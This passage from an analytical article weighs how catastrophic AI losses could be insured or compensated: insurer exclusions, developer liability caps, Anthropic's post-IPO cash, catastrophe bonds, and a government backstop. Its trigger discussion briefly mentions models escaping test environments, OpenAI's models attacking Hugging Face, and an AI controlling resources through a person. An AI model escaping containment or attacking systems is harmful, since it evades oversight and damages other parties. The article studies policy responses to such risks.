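- injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation
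- personal and advertising injury only
- injury and property damage from the company's products and completed work

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April. But insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to apply its exclusion. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

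A business that loses its insurance cover may not recover much from the developer either. OpenAI's standard terms limit most claims by a business customer to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could therefore recover at most $100,000.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. One sign of such a market is a policy for small businesses that use AI agents, which the insurer Cowbell will sell from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Losses have also been small so far. The insurer Allianz thinks the AI cases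 it is tracking could cost the industry around $100 million, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about losses of this size, but a market that can easily pay such claims could still be thousands of times too small for a catastrophe.

### Past disasters and the developers' money

Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion, and the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at roughly $16 trillion. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005. The table compares these losses and what insurers paid after the September 11 attacks with OpenAI's reported insurance coverage and Anthropic's cash.

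| Disaster | Cost | Share that $300 million of cover would pay | Share that Anthropic's cash would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | $10 billion | 3% | All |
| September 11 attacks | $32.5 billion (insured losses only) | 0.9% | All |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 0.2% | All |
| Covid-19 in the US | $16 trillion | 0.002% | 1.6% |

Anthropic has this much cash because it sold shares to the public in November. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* puts its cash and short-term investments after the sale at $237.2 billion. finanzen.at's *Here's How Much Cash Anthropic Has After Its IPO* (2026) reports that the banks that ran the sale then bought another 147 million shares at $83 each. That brings the total to about $249 billion before fees. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Your AI Reference (2026) puts OpenAI's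 value in March at $852 billion.

The developer worth $100 billion in the earlier examples is therefore small by the standards of late 2026. A developer worth $1.5 trillion would spend $1 billion to halve a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, because that would cut its own expected loss from $15 billion to $7.5 billion. It would still be too willing to build the system, since society's expected loss would be $25 billion.

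### Why the value may disappear when victims need it

A company can lose $1.5 trillion in value without its victims receiving anything close to that. Anthropic's cash is about a sixth of its value. The rest is what investors will pay for its future profits, which depend on customers using its models and governments allowing them. A disaster could end both. The company could not easily raise money by selling new shares either, because buyers would know their money was going to the victims.

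Share prices can fall this far without a disaster. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $82.79 six days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. The drop reduced the shares' total value by roughly $260 billion, more than the cash the company had.

Victims would also have to share the cash with Anthropic's other creditors. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion over several years, mostly on computing. Suppose it went bankrupt owing victims $1 trillion, and its suppliers could claim the full $900.9 billion with equal priority. Victims would get about $131 billion of the $249 billion, or 13 cents for each dollar owed. In practice the suppliers' claims would be smaller, because some of the contracts allow cancellation and suppliers could rent the computers to other customers, though there might be few of those after an AI disaster.

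Other developers would probably lose value at the same time. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and new regulation that hurt Anthropic's own business, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Those losses would leave less money to collect through shared residual liability. Google would hold up better than a company that sells only AI, because it could still sell advertising.

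### Reti and Weil's catastrophe bonds

Money is safer from such a collapse if someone sets it aside beforehand and invests it in something other than AI companies. In January 2026, Weil and Daniel Reti, who runs a start-up that measures AI risk, proposed doing this with catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Insurers have used them since the 1990s, mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes.

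Under the proposal in AI Frontiers, a developer would set up a separate company to issue the bond. If investors bought $100 million of bonds, that company would hold the money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly sum called a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If no disaster happened before the bond ended, the investors would get their $100 million back. If one did, some or all of the money would go towards the damage.

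Reti and Weil set the coupon at

*e* + *m* × *e*,

where *e* is the share of the money that investors should expect to lose each year, and *m* is a multiple that rewards them for taking the risk. They estimate *e* at 2% and *m* at 4 to 6, so the developer would pay between 2% + 4 × 2% = 10% and 2% + 6 × 2% = 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support $357 million of bonds at 14%, or $500 million at 10%.

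The bonds would be expensive for developers, who would pay investors $50 million a year to cover expected losses of $7 million to $10 million, or $5 to $7 for each dollar of expected payout. Anthropic could instead set aside its share of the larger amount, $100 million, which is 0.04% of its cash. Large developers would therefore have little reason to buy this cover unless a regulator required it, an option that Reti and Weil mention.

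They think the market for these bonds could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same prices, $5 billion of bonds would cost $500 million to $700 million a year and cover half the losses from another cyberattack the size of NotPetya.

newmoney's *Ομόλογα καταστροφών* puts the value of all catastrophe bonds in 2026 at about $66 billion, enough to pay for about half the losses from Hurricane Katrina, or 1.3% of a $5 trillion loss. It is hard to imagine the market growing much larger, because investors must put up a dollar for every dollar of cover, whereas ordinary insurers can promise more than they hold. In 2026, brokers were considering new bonds for data centres, but Singh says in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* that these would mainly cover natural disasters.

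### Whether the bonds would make developers safer

Reti and Weil care at least as much about preventing disasters as about paying for them. They would tie each developer's coupon to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices similar to a credit rating.

The financial incentive would be tiny at first. If the safest developer paid 10% a year on its bonds and the most dangerous paid 14%, the difference on $100 million of bonds would be $4 million a year. No developer would spend $1 billion on safety to save that. On $1 billion of bonds, the difference would still be only $40 million a year. The outside audits that the index requires might matter more, because customers and regulators could also use the results.

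The public could also learn something about the risk from the price of the bonds, though not very precisely. A 12% coupon could mean that investors expect to lose 2% a year and want six times that, or that they expect to lose 4% and want three times that. Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they didn't understand under what conditions they would lose their money. The price would not reflect the risk of extinction, for the same reason that prices in a prediction market would not.

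### When the bonds would pay

Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger. The first, a court award, is accurate but slow, and the investors' money might have to stay locked up until the case ended. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over a claim of about $1.4 billion from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack and did not settle until January 2024.

A parametric trigger would release the money as soon as someone measured a specified event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. That would be much faster, but the payout might not match the harm. If the trigger were a model escaping from its test environment, investors could have lost up to $500 million when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, far more than the damage seems to justify. A narrower trigger might miss a real disaster. One reader asked what would happen if the resources were in the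 name of a person the AI system controlled, or if AI helped someone obtain a biological weapon.

The bonds could also pay when AI losses across the whole industry passed a certain total. This would avoid the need to work out whose model was responsible, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. Allianz finds this difficult even with today's claims, some of which insurers may record as cyber or crime losses.

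Their most sensible suggestion combines two triggers. A technical failure would move the money into a locked account, and a court would later decide whether to release it. This would keep the money safe, but victims would still have to wait. Another reader objected that the catastrophes people worry about most would leave no courts, measurements or industry, though ordinary insurance would fail then too.

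Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. An AI disaster would reduce the value of both AI shares and the bonds. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares. Suppose an investor buys $100 million of bonds with a 12% coupon and bets $200 million against AI shares. If a disaster wipes out the bonds and halves the share price, the bet gains $100 million, which covers the loss. But if there is no disaster and the shares rise by 20%, the bet loses $40 million, which is more than three years of coupons. Investors would probably demand a higher coupon instead, which would make the cover even more expensive.

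### A government backstop

Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses. Governments have done this before when insurers withdrew. Britain created a terrorism fund called Pool Re in 1993 after bombings in London, and the United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop for AI like the one for nuclear power. It cites a sketch by a group that includes insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would back both. Lawmakers would have to define an AI catastrophe in advance and decide who could declare one, or lawyers might argue about it for years.

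A backstop has a cost even in years when it pays nothing. If there is a 1% chance each year of a $1 trillion loss, a promise to pay everything above $30 billion is worth $9.7 billion a year. CSIS leaves this out when it argues that the backstop would never pay out, and so would cost nothing, if private insurers manage without help. Trout's government indemnity would charge developers for such a promise, while a free backstop would subsidise them. The group behind the sketch also warns that the terrorism programme works as a subsidy in practice, and cites evidence that it has made the people it protects less careful.

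A large state can pay far more than any company. Congress provided about $4.6 trillion for Covid-19 relief, though that was only 29% of Trout's $16 trillion figure. An AI disaster could hit many countries at once, and most of them could not borrow on that scale.

### Who could cover a loss of each size

These figures allow a rough sorting of losses, with each death valued at $10 million:

| Loss | Example | Who could pay | What could reach it |
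|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 million | 50 deaths | An insurance pool, or a large developer | Ordinary lawsuits, commercial insurance, the first catastrophe bonds |
| $500 million to $100 billion | 1,000 deaths ($10 billion) | The richest developers | Strict liability or negligence; for smaller developers, compulsory insurance or a mutual |
| $100 billion to $5 trillion | 100,000 deaths ($1 trillion) | A large state, with some help from developers | A government backstop, shared residual liability |
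| Over $5 trillion, with survivors | A million deaths ($10 trillion) | Nobody in full | Trout's fee, punitive damages after near misses |
| Extinction | Eight billion deaths ($80 quadrillion) | Nobody | Payments beforehand, a fee or a ban |

How large a disaster could be paid for depends on the developer. A start-up worth $1 billion could not pay for 1,000 deaths, so compensating the victims would take an insurance pool with much higher limits than insurers now offer. Insurance would add almost nothing to what Anthropic could pay, because the company holds about 125 times the $2 billion of cover that Trout would require.

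In the third band, a backstop would compensate victims but do little to make developers careful unless the developers paid for it in advance. Shared residual liability would give developers a reason to watch one another, but payouts could not exceed what their companies were still worth.

Nobody could compensate for the losses in the last two bands, so a scheme can help only by changing how developers act beforehand. Punitive damages could do this if near misses were common enough. Charging developers directly for the risk would not require a near miss, but even the richest could afford very little risk at full price. At $10 million per life, a company that handed over all of its $1.5 trillion could pay for an extinction risk of about 19 in a million, roughly 1/200 of the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.
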